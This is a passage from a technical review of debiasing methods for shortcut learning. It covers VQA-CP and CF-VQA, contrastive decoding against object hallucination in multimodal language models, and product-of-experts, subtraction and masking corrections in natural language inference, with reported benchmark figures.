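*L* = −log *p̂*(*a*) + *w* · *H*(softmax(*g*(*x*) log *b*)),

where *p̂*(*a*) is the combined probability of the correct answer, *w* is a constant and *H* is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The penalty pushes the bias-only part away from a uniform distribution, so it has to influence the result.

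On VQA-CP v2, the plain product scored 39.93%, barely above the 39.18% from ordinary training. Learned-Mixin added about 9 points and the entropy penalty another 3. But Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's weight, *w*, on the test set because they had no other shifted data, which they acknowledged was an important caveat. Their bias-only model also takes only the question type as input, and Agrawal and colleagues used that same variable to build the split.

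RUBi gives its question-only branch the whole question. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and this number multiplies the main model's score during training. The joint loss is

*L*_RUBi = *L*_QM + *L*_QO.

The first term is the loss on the multiplied scores, and the second is the loss on the question-only branch's answers. The second term does not update the question encoder, which both models share, because that would teach the main model the shortcut. In an illustration by Cadene and colleagues, multiplying the scores lowers the loss on a yellow banana from 0.22 to 0.06 and raises it on a green one from 0.69 to 1.20. They remove the question-only branch after training.

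### Keeping the question-only model and subtracting it

Suppose a model that sees a green banana gives "yellow" a score of 2.0 and "green" 1.7. From the question alone, the scores are 1.5 and 0.2. Subtracting them leaves 0.5 for "yellow" and 1.5 for "green", so the answer changes to "green". Before the subtraction, the image had raised the score of "green" more than "yellow", but not enough to overcome the shortcut.

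In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) introduced CF-VQA, which builds on this idea. They argued that the question supplies useful context as well as a shortcut. For example, "what color" limits the answer to colours, and a method that drops the question-only branch can't use what that branch has learned about such limits. In one of their examples, RUBi tended to answer yes or no to a question asking whether something is large or small.

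CF-VQA has three branches. One scores the answers from the question (*z_q*), one from the image (*z_v*) and one from both together (*z_k*). A fusion rule combines these into a total score *Z*. The joint training loss is

*L* = *L*_VQA(*v*, *q*, *a*) + *L*_QA(*q*, *a*) + *L*_VA(*v*, *a*),

with one term each for the combined score, the question-only branch and the image-only branch. CF-VQA is therefore not a pure inference-time correction. It trains its branches jointly, much as RUBi does, and differs in what it does with the question-only branch afterwards.

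At inference, it compares the full score with the score the model would give if it had only the question. An asterisk marks an input that the model doesn't receive:

total effect = *Z*(*q*, *v*, *k*) − *Z*(*q*\*, *v*\*, *k*\*)

direct effect of the question = *Z*(*q*, *v*\*, *k*\*) − *Z*(*q*\*, *v*\*, *k*\*)

total minus direct effect = *Z*(*q*, *v*, *k*) − *Z*(*q*, *v*\*, *k*\*)

A neural network can't process a missing input, so CF-VQA replaces the output of each blocked branch with a constant *c*, the same for every answer. A further loss term adjusts only *c*, to make the two compared scores about equally spread across the answers.

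Whether subtracting the question-only score differs from dropping it depends on the fusion rule. If *Z* were *z_q* + *z_v* + *z_k*, the last line would reduce to *z_v* + *z_k* − 2*c*, so the question-only score would cancel out and subtracting it would have the same effect as dropping it. Niu and colleagues used two nonlinear rules instead. The summed version is *Z* = log σ(*z_q* + *z_v* + *z_k*), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The harmonic version multiplies σ(*z_q*), σ(*z_v*) and σ(*z_k*) to get *m*, and sets *Z* = log(*m*/(1 + *m*)).

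With the summed version, subtracting can even give an answer that contradicts the image. Suppose the question-only branch scores "no" at 2 and "yes" at −2, the branch that uses both inputs scores them at 3 and 1, and *z_v* and *c* are zero. Dropping the question-only branch gives "no", by 3 to 1. Subtracting gives log σ(5) − log σ(2) = 0.12 for "no" and log σ(−1) − log σ(−2) = 0.81 for "yes", so "yes" wins. The question alone already put the score for "no" close to its maximum, so the image could raise it only a little. This can be over-correction, since "no" loses only because the question made it likely.

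### What the subtraction adds

The table gives the accuracies Niu and colleagues reported. UpDn and S-MRL are base models from before 2020. The last column gives each method's accuracy after retraining on VQA v2.

| Base model and method | Question-only model at inference | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | none | 39.74% | 63.48% |
| UpDn, Learned-Mixin | dropped | 48.78% | 63.26% |
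| UpDn, Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | dropped | 52.01% | 56.35% |
| UpDn, CF-VQA (harmonic) | subtracted | 49.74% | 63.73% |
| UpDn, CF-VQA (summed) | subtracted | 53.55% | 63.54% |
| S-MRL, ordinary training | none | 38.46% | 63.10% |
| S-MRL, RUBi | dropped | 47.11% | 61.16% |
| S-MRL, RUBi with subtraction | subtracted | 54.69% | 60.53% |

On UpDn, CF-VQA looks better than Learned-Mixin. With the entropy penalty, Learned-Mixin reaches 52.01% on the shifted test set but loses about 7 points on VQA v2, where CF-VQA loses none. The methods also differ in how they train the main model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the bias at inference rather than during training.

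The two RUBi rows come closer to doing so. They differ only in the constant *c* added in training and in the rule for choosing an answer. Subtracting the question-only model instead of dropping it raises the score by 7.6 points on VQA-CP v2 and lowers it by 0.6 on VQA v2.

Niu and colleagues made the same comparison with their own branches. In their rerun, UpDn scored 37.69% with ordinary training. After joint training with the summed rule, it scored 47.29% when the extra branches were dropped and 53.55% when they were subtracted. With the harmonic rule, dropping gave 47.97% and subtracting gave 49.74%. Training therefore added about 10 points with either rule, and subtraction added about 6 more with the summed rule and 2 with the harmonic rule. The order was the same on the other two base models.

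Subtraction helped mostly on yes/no questions. With the summed rule on UpDn, accuracy rose from 72.26% to 91.15% on yes/no questions, from 12.54% to 13.03% on questions about numbers, and from 43.74% to 44.97% on all other questions.

The result also depends heavily on how the method represents a missing input. On S-MRL with the summed rule, accuracy was 55.05% with the single constant, 38.06% when the constants followed the answer frequencies of the training set, and 27.52% when each answer had its own freely learned constant. The last two results are below ordinary training. For Learned-Mixin, subtraction could add more than 8 points with the best possible constant, but the usual way of fitting the constant failed to find it.

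In all these rows, the question-only model is subtracted from a network that already had debiased training, so the results don't measure how well the inference-time correction works after ordinary training.

### Whether VQA-CP rewards the right thing

The large gains on yes/no questions may be due more to how VQA-CP was constructed than to the methods. A yes/no question has two likely answers, so if Agrawal and colleagues' procedure put the "no" group of some question type into training and the "yes" group into the test set, a model can do well by giving whichever answer was rare in training.

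In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) built a "model" that looks up the question type, inverts the training frequencies of the answers, and picks one at random. It uses neither the image nor the rest of the question. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, beating every published method in their comparison on both. It scored 0.02% on all other questions.

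Another test used an ordinarily trained UpDn and always rejected its highest-scoring answer. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, but on questions held out from the training set it fell from 79.45% to 44.12%.

They criticize three practices. Most methods exploit the known difference between the training and test sets, whether or not their designers intended this. Many researchers tune on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Nearly all check accuracy on ordinary data by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so inverting their frequencies has little effect.

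Their own training-time method shows how large a loss of accuracy can be missed under the third practice. It pairs questions with random images and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high score without visual evidence. With a strong penalty, accuracy on the VQA-CP test set rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, slightly above CF-VQA's best result, but accuracy on held-out questions from the VQA-CP training set fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. When the model was retrained on VQA v2, as in the third practice, it appeared to lose less than 3 points.

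This undermines the last column of the table above as evidence against over-correction. Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful if researchers evaluate a single trained model on both kinds of data and focus on questions other than yes/no and number questions. The answers to these other questions are much harder to guess.

CF-VQA partly meets the first of these demands. Niu and colleagues report its accuracy on held-out questions distributed like the training data in their supplementary results. The harmonic version on UpDn scored 65.47%, about the same as the 64.73% that Teney and colleagues measured for ordinary training. Its yes/no accuracy was also almost the same (79.09% against 79.45%), so it does not seem to have simply reversed its answers.

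The summed version has the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, but it is also the one that loses accuracy on familiar data. On S-MRL, it scored 57.86% on held-out questions and only 66.24% on yes/no questions. For UpDn, the results table appears to have two rows mixed up, so the overall score is either 60.29% or 63.08%, both below ordinary training.

The case for subtraction is weak on the harder questions. Across the three base models, both fusion rules and RUBi, subtracting the question-only model instead of dropping it changed accuracy on these questions by between −1.2 and +3.7 points. It is also uncertain whether the whole method improves accuracy on them. CF-VQA's harmonic version scored 45.19% on UpDn, above the 41.72% that Niu and colleagues got when they reran ordinary training but below the 46.05% they cite from earlier work.

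Niu and colleagues also objected to methods like the random-image penalty. They said that generating extra training examples changes the answer frequencies in the training data, which defeats the purpose of VQA-CP, and they left such methods out of their main comparison. Excluding them is fair for a benchmark, but a developer who only wants a model that uses the image has no reason to do so.

### The same subtraction in multimodal language models

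Since these experiments, multimodal language models have largely replaced systems that choose an answer from a fixed list. These models take an image and text as input and generate their answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can still rely on a similar shortcut and mention a chair that isn't in the image because chairs usually stand next to tables, an error called object hallucination.

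Contrastive decoding tries to remove it with no additional training. It runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once on an input that should make it rely more on the shortcut. If *ℓ* is a token's normal score and *ℓ′* is its score in the second run, the corrected score is

(1 + α)*ℓ* − α*ℓ′* = *ℓ* + α(*ℓ* − *ℓ′*).

With the banana scores above and α set to 1, "yellow" gets 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 and "green" gets 1.7 + 1.5 = 3.2. With α below 0.3, "yellow" would still score higher. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correction helps only if the gap between the two runs is larger for the true answer than for the false one.

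The methods differ in how they disturb the second run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. All three papers had reported gains on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

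Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, disputed these gains. They tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token). On one set of POPE questions, the model answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The noisy image had made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting the scores from that image pushed every answer towards "yes", whether or not the object was there.

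To show that this push was enough, Yin and colleagues changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. This crude rule reached 89.6% on the first set of questions, more than VCD. As with VQA-CP, a method can gain accuracy by moving its answers towards the frequencies in the test set.

Another part of the gain comes from a filter that these methods apply alongside the subtraction. It discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest one, often a tenth. For one question about a mobile phone, the model gave "no", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The filter removes "yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no". When Yin and colleagues used the filter alone with LLaVA-v1.5-7B, it matched VCD to within 0.1 points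 on two of three sets of questions. On the third, it produced 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain, so their claim that the filter explains nearly all of the gain is slightly too strong.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction pushes wrong "yes" answers towards "no" more than right ones. They used the questions, out of 9,000 from POPE, to which LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes". In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, VCD pushed the wrong one more towards "no" 52.3% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. It made "yes" more likely for 96.5% of the wrong answers. ICD and SID did somewhat better on the pairwise test, at 63.9% and 69.1%, but SID still pushed both kinds of answer towards "yes" on average, and ICD's correction was too small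 to change most answers.

Adding one constant to the "yes" score on every question gave 86.86% accuracy, above both greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant by its accuracy on the same questions, so this is not a fair estimate of its accuracy elsewhere. The result still shows that the gains on POPE require no information about the individual image.

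Bendre and colleagues found a plausible reason for the failure. During the second run, the network's internal activations still indicated whether the object was present, even though the image was noisy. Subtracting that run therefore removes some of the evidence along with the shortcut. The question-only branch in CF-VQA doesn't have this problem because it never receives the image. Bendre and colleagues did not test the variants of contrastive decoding that remove the image completely.

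Their results on captions are also negative and cover newer models. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 31.2% of randomly sampled captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. VCD lowered this to 28.8%, the filter alone to 23.5%, and greedy decoding to 22.8%. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, replacing VCD's correction with random noise of similar size lowered the share of such captions from 57.2% to 51.4%. However, the analysis of internal activations covers only one model and one benchmark.

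Training could supply a better model to subtract. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports that noisy images sometimes fail to make a model hallucinate, and subtraction may then lower the probability of the correct answer. Its method instead trains a component to produce a distorted version of the image that brings out likely hallucinations, then subtracts the resulting scores. Like CF-VQA, it uses both training and inference. In a handful of selected examples, it corrected errors that VCD left in place and preserved correct answers that were lost under both VCD and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model itself on pairs of better and worse answers. These examples can't establish that the method is more reliable in general.

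Not every contrastive method fails in the way that Yin and colleagues described. Chen and colleagues compared four of them on questions about whether an object was present:

| Method | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.36% | 8.11% | 83.12% |
| VCD | 76.64% | 10.36% | 83.14% |
| ICD | 72.91% | 7.02% | 82.94% |
| SID | 78.31% | 8.91% | 84.70% |
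| AvisC | 76.02% | 7.04% | 84.49% |

The model answers "yes" more often with VCD and SID in both columns, and less often with ICD in both. Only AvisC, which uses the model's attention to decide how to alter the image information in the second run, improves on both kinds of question. The improvements are small, at 1.7 and 1.1 points, but a uniform shift towards "yes" or "no" can't produce both. SID has the highest overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose a method that makes the model report absent objects more often than it does without correction.

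## Natural language inference: applying both corrections to one model

In the visual question answering experiments, Niu and colleagues subtracted the question-only model from networks already trained with debiasing. Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) have also tried subtraction on ordinarily trained networks, so we can compare each correction alone with both together. In NLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

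### Shortcuts in pairs of sentences

The shortcuts come from how people wrote the training data. For MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs, annotators received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For entailment they tended to reuse the premise's words, as in "The singer walked" after "The singer walked to the theater". For contradiction they used unusually many negations. A model can therefore learn that high word overlap means entailment and that "not" or "nobody" means contradiction.

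McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS in 2019 to expose the overlap shortcut. It has 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The nurse near the singer walked" does not entail "The singer walked". A model that always predicts "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

Fact verification is a similar task. The FEVER data set pairs a claim with evidence, and the model classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. Negations in the claim predict "refutes". Schuster and colleagues designed the symmetric test set so that a model given only the claim can do no better than chance. It has two versions, each with just over 700 pairs. The experiments below also cover paraphrase identification, with models trained on question pairs from Quora (QQP) and tested on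 PAWS, a shifted test set that targets word overlap.

### Why the second correction can be redundant

In the ideal case, product-of-experts training and subtraction after ordinary training give the same result. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that an ordinarily trained model gives to label *y*, *b*(*y*) the bias-only model's probability and *m*(*y*) that of the main model in product-of-experts training. The loss applies to the product of *m* and *b*, rescaled by a constant *Z*. That product and the ordinary model minimise the same loss on the same data. If both fit perfectly, they reach the same probabilities:

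*m*(*y*) · *b*(*y*) / *Z* = *p*(*y*), so *m*(*y*) is proportional to *p*(*y*) / *b*(*y*).

Subtracting after ordinary training gives log *p*(*y*) − log *b*(*y*), the logarithm of the same quotient. A developer who trains with a product of experts and then subtracts the bias-only model divides by *b*(*y*) twice, which gives *p*(*y*) / *b*(*y*)².

Take two sentence pairs with high overlap, and only two labels. The table gives the probability of entailment followed by that of non-entailment.

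| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Ordinary model | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| After one division | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.31 |
| After two divisions | 0.13 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.64 |

In pair A, the ordinary model gives entailment a lower probability than the overlap alone would justify, so the rest of the text must be evidence against entailment. One division changes the answer to "non-entailment", and the second only makes the model overconfident. In pair B, the rest of the text is evidence for entailment. One division leaves the answer as "entailment", but two change it to "non-entailment", the same over-correction as subtracting the grass twice in the cow and camel example.

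In practice, the bias-only model's probabilities may be wrong. Suppose 95% of the training pairs with high overlap are entailed (odds of 19 to 1), but the bias-only model assigns them a probability of 80% (4 to 1). Product training then leaves odds of 4.75 to 1 in the main model. Subtracting the same bias-only model afterwards cuts them to about 1.2 to 1, so the second correction removes most of the bias that the first one missed.

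A more direct remedy is to correct the bias-only model's probabilities. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that inaccurate probabilities can harm debiasing, and found that existing bias-only models produce them. Calibrating the bias-only model before training the main model consistently raised accuracy on shifted test sets for NLI and fact verification.

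The derivation can also fail if a large network memorises its training labels, which leaves product training little to improve. Group DRO had the same problem on Waterbirds.

### Four ways of training, with and without subtraction

Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, trained BERT-base, a language network of 110 million parameters, in four ways and then tried two kinds of subtraction on each result. Apart from ordinary training, they used:

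- reweighting, which divides each example's loss by the bias-only model's probability for the correct label;
- product-of-experts training;
- confidence regularisation, which trains a new model on the predictions of an ordinarily trained "teacher", after making them less confident wherever the bias-only model is right.

Every debiasing method used the same bias-only model, so the comparison between correcting during training and at inference is fair in that respect. But for NLI and paraphrases, this model was a logistic regression on the share of overlapping words and on two other patterns that HANS tests directly. All the methods therefore started from an unusually accurate model of the shortcut.

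The fused subtraction follows CF-VQA's summed rule and computes log σ(*P_b* + *P_m*) − log σ(*P_b* + *c*), where *P_m* and *P_b* are the outputs of the main and bias-only models. The direct subtraction computes *P_m* − *c* · *P_b*. In both, the constant *c* controls the strength of the correction. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues chose *c* on ordinary validation data, by making the two sides of the subtraction about equally confident, so they needed no shifted data.

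The direct version subtracts probabilities rather than their logarithms, but with two labels and *c* = 1 it always picks the same label as division. The fused version can make a much weaker correction. For pair A with *c* = 0.5, it gives 0.04 for entailment and −0.07 for non-entailment, so the answer does not change.

The table shows accuracy for MNLI and FEVER and macro F1 for QQP and PAWS, averaged over five runs. Macro F1 weights both labels equally, even when one is rare. HANS, the two symmetric sets and PAWS are the shifted test sets.

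| Training and correction | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | HANS | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.83 | 86.25 | 94.03 | 65.55 | 57.41 | 63.85 | 31.34 |
| Ordinary, fused | 84.82 | 86.46 | 93.97 | 66.66 | 57.82 | 64.19 | 31.96 |
| Ordinary, direct | 84.78 | 86.47 | 93.81 | 68.08 | 58.02 | 64.30 | 35.12 |
| Reweighting | 84.84 | 82.53 | 93.10 | 66.96 | 60.73 | 62.92 | 44.16 |
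| Reweighting, fused | 84.84 | 81.87 | 93.02 | 68.18 | 61.06 | 63.32 | 44.92 |
| Reweighting, direct | 84.80 | 81.50 | 92.77 | 69.47 | 61.37 | 63.32 | 49.36 |
| Product of experts | 84.21 | 85.45 | 93.23 | 69.86 | 60.92 | 65.37 | 43.97 |
| Product of experts, fused | 84.13 | 85.04 | 93.16 | 70.94 | 61.51 | 65.73 | 45.08 |
| Product of experts, direct | 83.94 | 84.98 | 92.81 | 72.24 | 61.70 | 65.67 | 50.70 |
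| Confidence regularisation | 85.10 | 86.38 | 92.73 | 66.32 | 60.08 | 66.18 | 32.69 |
| Confidence regularisation, fused | 85.03 | 85.01 | 92.62 | 68.23 | 61.12 | 66.24 | 35.03 |
| Confidence regularisation, direct | 84.92 | 80.74 | 91.51 | 70.99 | 61.59 | 66.26 | 58.50 |

The paper claims that subtraction improves results on shifted data "in all settings", and it does in all 32 comparisons, but half of the gains are smaller than one point. On the second symmetric set, no gain exceeds 0.45 points, and the smallest, 0.06 points, is less than half a sentence pair per run. On HANS, the gains range from 1.1 to 4.7 points. The largest gain in the table, 25.8 points on PAWS after confidence regularisation, comes from a set of only 677 pairs.

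The paper also claims that accuracy on ordinary data stays high. This is true on MNLI, where no pairing loses more than 0.3 points. But on FEVER, direct subtraction after confidence regularisation loses 5.6 points and gains only 0.1 to 1.5 on the symmetric sets.

At these settings, the two stages don't look redundant. On HANS, product-of-experts training improves on ordinary training by 4.3 points, direct subtraction by 2.5, and the two together by 6.7, close to the sum of the separate gains. The derivation assumes a full-strength subtraction, but the chosen *c* made it weaker, so these results don't contradict the derivation.

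### Subtraction at full strength

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also reported results for direct subtraction without the strength control (*c* = 1). The first row repeats the results for product-of-experts training without subtraction.

| Training and correction | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | HANS | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, none | 84.21 | 85.45 | 93.23 | 69.86 | 60.92 | 65.37 | 43.97 |
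| Ordinary, full strength | 84.12 | 85.96 | 93.41 | 70.46 | 61.31 | 65.90 | 44.44 |
| Reweighting, full strength | 84.69 | 73.72 | 91.88 | 71.71 | 62.99 | 62.30 | 55.97 |
| Product of experts, full strength | 83.75 | 79.49 | 91.93 | 73.71 | 62.82 | 64.41 | 56.69 |
| Confidence regularisation, full strength | 84.53 | 67.41 | 80.52 | 72.49 | 61.42 | 60.76 | 42.21 |

In the first two rows, an ordinary model with one full subtraction scores within 0.6 points of product-of-experts training on all seven test sets, and slightly higher on six. The derivation predicts this result, which is the study's best evidence that the choice of stage makes almost no difference when both stages use the same bias-only model at full strength. The two models may still answer individual pairs differently, but with scores this close, neither stage is likely to be much more reliable than the other.

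Subtracting from the product-trained model as well adds another 3.9 points on HANS and 12.7 on PAWS, but loses 6.0 on ordinary FEVER data and 1.0 on the second symmetric set. The second correction therefore removes too much in fact verification, while on HANS a single correction had not removed enough.

Confidence regularisation drops the most, from 86.4% to 67.4% on FEVER. This may be because it lowers the model's confidence most on the examples where the subtraction is largest. In training, it raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − *b*, where *b* is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, and rescales them. With two labels, if the teacher gives the correct one 0.95 and *b* is 0.90, the new model learns to give it only 0.57. Subtracting the bias-only model's probabilities, 0.90 from 0.57 and 0.10 from 0.43, then makes the wrong label win. With the teacher's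 original 0.95, the correct label would still have won.

A developer who combines the stages should therefore retune the subtraction strength for each trained model. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues' rule does this without shifted data, but it did not prevent a 5.6-point loss on FEVER.

### Where the gains on HANS come from

HANS tests three patterns. In the lexical overlap pattern, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. In the subsequence pattern, it copies an unbroken stretch of the premise. In the constituent pattern, it copies a complete grammatical unit, such as "the actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge left". The table gives accuracy for each pattern, with direct subtraction at the chosen *c* in the last column.

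| Pattern and correct label | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Product of experts, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 97.5% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 71.0% | 75.7% | 79.9% |
| Subsequence, entailment | 99.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 10.6% | 13.8% | 19.8% |
| Constituent, entailment | 99.8% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 14.8% | 37.0% | 46.7% |

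The overall score is 72.24%, but the model is still wrong on four out of five pairs in its worst group. For every pattern, each correction raises accuracy on non-entailed pairs and lowers it on entailed ones. This trade-off is almost unavoidable with subtraction. All HANS pairs have complete word overlap, so the bias-only model's features can differ only in which pattern is present, and it can give only a few different outputs across the whole set. Subtracting those outputs is therefore close to moving one decision threshold per pattern. Like the separate thresholds for land and water backgrounds, this can't improve how the main model ranks pairs with the same pattern.

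Neither correction helps much on some kinds of sentence pair. For example, "The artist believed the scientists slept" does not entail "The artist believed the scientists". BERT gets 0.3% of such pairs right after ordinary training, 0.8% after product-of-experts training and 1.2% after both corrections. It may never have learned the grammar that these pairs require, which would leave a correction nothing to recover. The corrections also lower accuracy on one kind of entailed pair, built on a conjunction, from 93.7% to 84.1% after product-of-experts training and to 77.6% after both.

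Subtraction has the advantage of working on models that someone else has trained. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues downloaded three trained NLI models and applied it without retraining. Direct subtraction raised HANS accuracy from 56.7% to 60.6% for a BERT-base model, from 73.1% to 75.1% for RoBERTa-large and from 71.4% to 73.7% for BART-large. MNLI accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. Uncorrected RoBERTa-large outperformed every BERT-base combination in the first table of results, so a larger base model helped more than either correction, as in the Waterbirds experiments.

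### Systems designed around both stages

Some systems give the two stages different jobs. Tian, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, assume that a hidden factor influences both the sentences and their labels. During training, they remove its influence by backdoor adjustment. In general form, this averages the prediction over the values *u* of the hidden factor, in proportion to how common each value is overall:

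P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_*u* P(*y* | *x*, *u*) P(*u*).

At inference, they subtract the bias's direct effect on the answer, much as CF-VQA does. They report that the whole system beats earlier debiasing methods on shifted test sets for NLI and fact verification while keeping its accuracy on ordinary data.

The double-division argument doesn't apply directly here because the training step adjusts for a hidden factor instead of dividing by the bias-only model. That adjustment could still overlap with the subtraction if the hidden factor is largely the annotators' writing habits, which produce the shortcuts. The overall scores show that the combination works, but not how much each correction contributes.

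In stance detection, the model judges whether a text is for or against a given target. A BERT model that reads a hostile tweet about Hillary Clinton's deleted emails answers "against" even if the stated target is atheism. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, add a text-only branch during training and subtract it at inference. They also train this branch to do badly at recognising whether the text mentions the target and whether it expresses any stance towards it. This is meant to leave only the shortcut in the branch, so that subtracting it removes less of the useful evidence. They report better results than existing debiasing methods on the original data and on most of the harder test sets. This way of combining the two stages is more promising than correcting twice with the same bias-only model, because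 training improves the estimate of what to subtract.

### Whether the shortcut is still inside the model

A network that does well on HANS may still represent word overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's representation. Their probes predicted whether a pair had complete word overlap, whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise, or whether it contained a negation.

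They measured how easily a probe could learn the property by counting the bits needed to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it. A value of 1 means the representation doesn't help, and a value of 4 means the probe cuts the message to a quarter of its length.

For word overlap on MNLI, compression was 1.9 in BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary training. In eight debiased versions, it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. The version with the highest compression also raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS from 38.9% to 74.0%. This version relied less on word overlap than the ordinarily trained model, even though word overlap was easier to extract from its representations.

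Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of data set and shortcut, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation on MNLI (−0.26), where compression rose even with some methods that did not improve results on the shifted set. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual values are imprecise. Two debiased models trained on SNLI, a similar NLI data set, also broke the pattern, with lower compression than the ordinarily trained model but better results on HANS.

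Varying the strength of a single debiasing method gives stronger evidence. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − *b*)^γ, where *b* is again the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. When *b* is 0.9, the weight is 0.1 if γ is 1 and 0.0001 if γ is 4. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4, the overlap and subsequence shortcuts became steadily easier to extract.

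A plausible explanation is that a network has to recognise high-overlap pairs to treat them with more caution. Clark and colleagues had seen something similar when product training taught a model to cancel the bias-only model's expected errors. Information that a probe can read does not necessarily influence the answer, and some of it may be useful, since negation affects the meaning of a sentence. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude only that unbiased predictions do not imply unbiased representations. The risk for a developer is in reusing the network, because a new last layer fitted to data with the old correlation could learn the shortcut again.

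### Masking weights instead of retraining them

A finished network can also be corrected by setting some of its weights to zero instead of subtracting scores. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) search for a mask that selects which weights of a fine-tuned BERT-base to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. The search uses the same debiased focal loss as training would. The developer can switch the mask on or off at inference, but finding it takes 12 passes through the training data, so the method falls between training-time and inference-time correction, like last-layer retraining.

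Meissner and colleagues used the same loss and the same bias-only models for retraining and for masking, so the two can be compared directly. The bias-only models were deliberately weak networks, which require no description of the shortcut. One was a very small BERT, and the other was trained on only 2,000 examples. The last column covers MNLI pairs that are entailed even though the hypothesis contains a negation.

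| Method | MNLI | HANS | Entailed despite negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Retraining, small bias-only model | 83.0% | 67.8% | 72.4% |
| Masking, small bias-only model | 82.2% | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| Retraining, bias-only model with little data | 81.0% | 67.1% | 74.8% |
| Masking, bias-only model with little data | 81.9% | 68.7% | 75.6% |
| Masking, hypothesis-only model | 82.9% | 64.3% | 79.0% |

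Masking does as well as retraining or slightly better on HANS, but worse on FEVER's symmetric set. With the small bias-only model, retraining reached 65.8%, while masking reached 63.4%, which is lower than the 64.1% from ordinary training.

The last column shows that, for both corrections, the methods that helped most on HANS made the model worse on entailed pairs with a negation. The model may have come to rely more on negation, or it may have become less likely to answer "entailment" in general. The test can't distinguish these explanations because every pair in it is entailed. Using a hypothesis-only model avoided this decline, but its HANS score was no better than that of masking with an ordinary loss (64.2%). Each bias-only model helped mainly against the shortcut it captured.

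### Training-time methods in 2025 and 2026

The results discussed so far date from 2021 and 2022. Newer training-time methods are designed to depend less on describing the shortcut in advance. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first finds the words that most influence an ordinary model's prediction. A bias-only model then predicts the label from those words alone. The more confident its prediction, the more likely the method is to mask those words during training. An extra loss term penalises the main model for changing its prediction when those words are masked.

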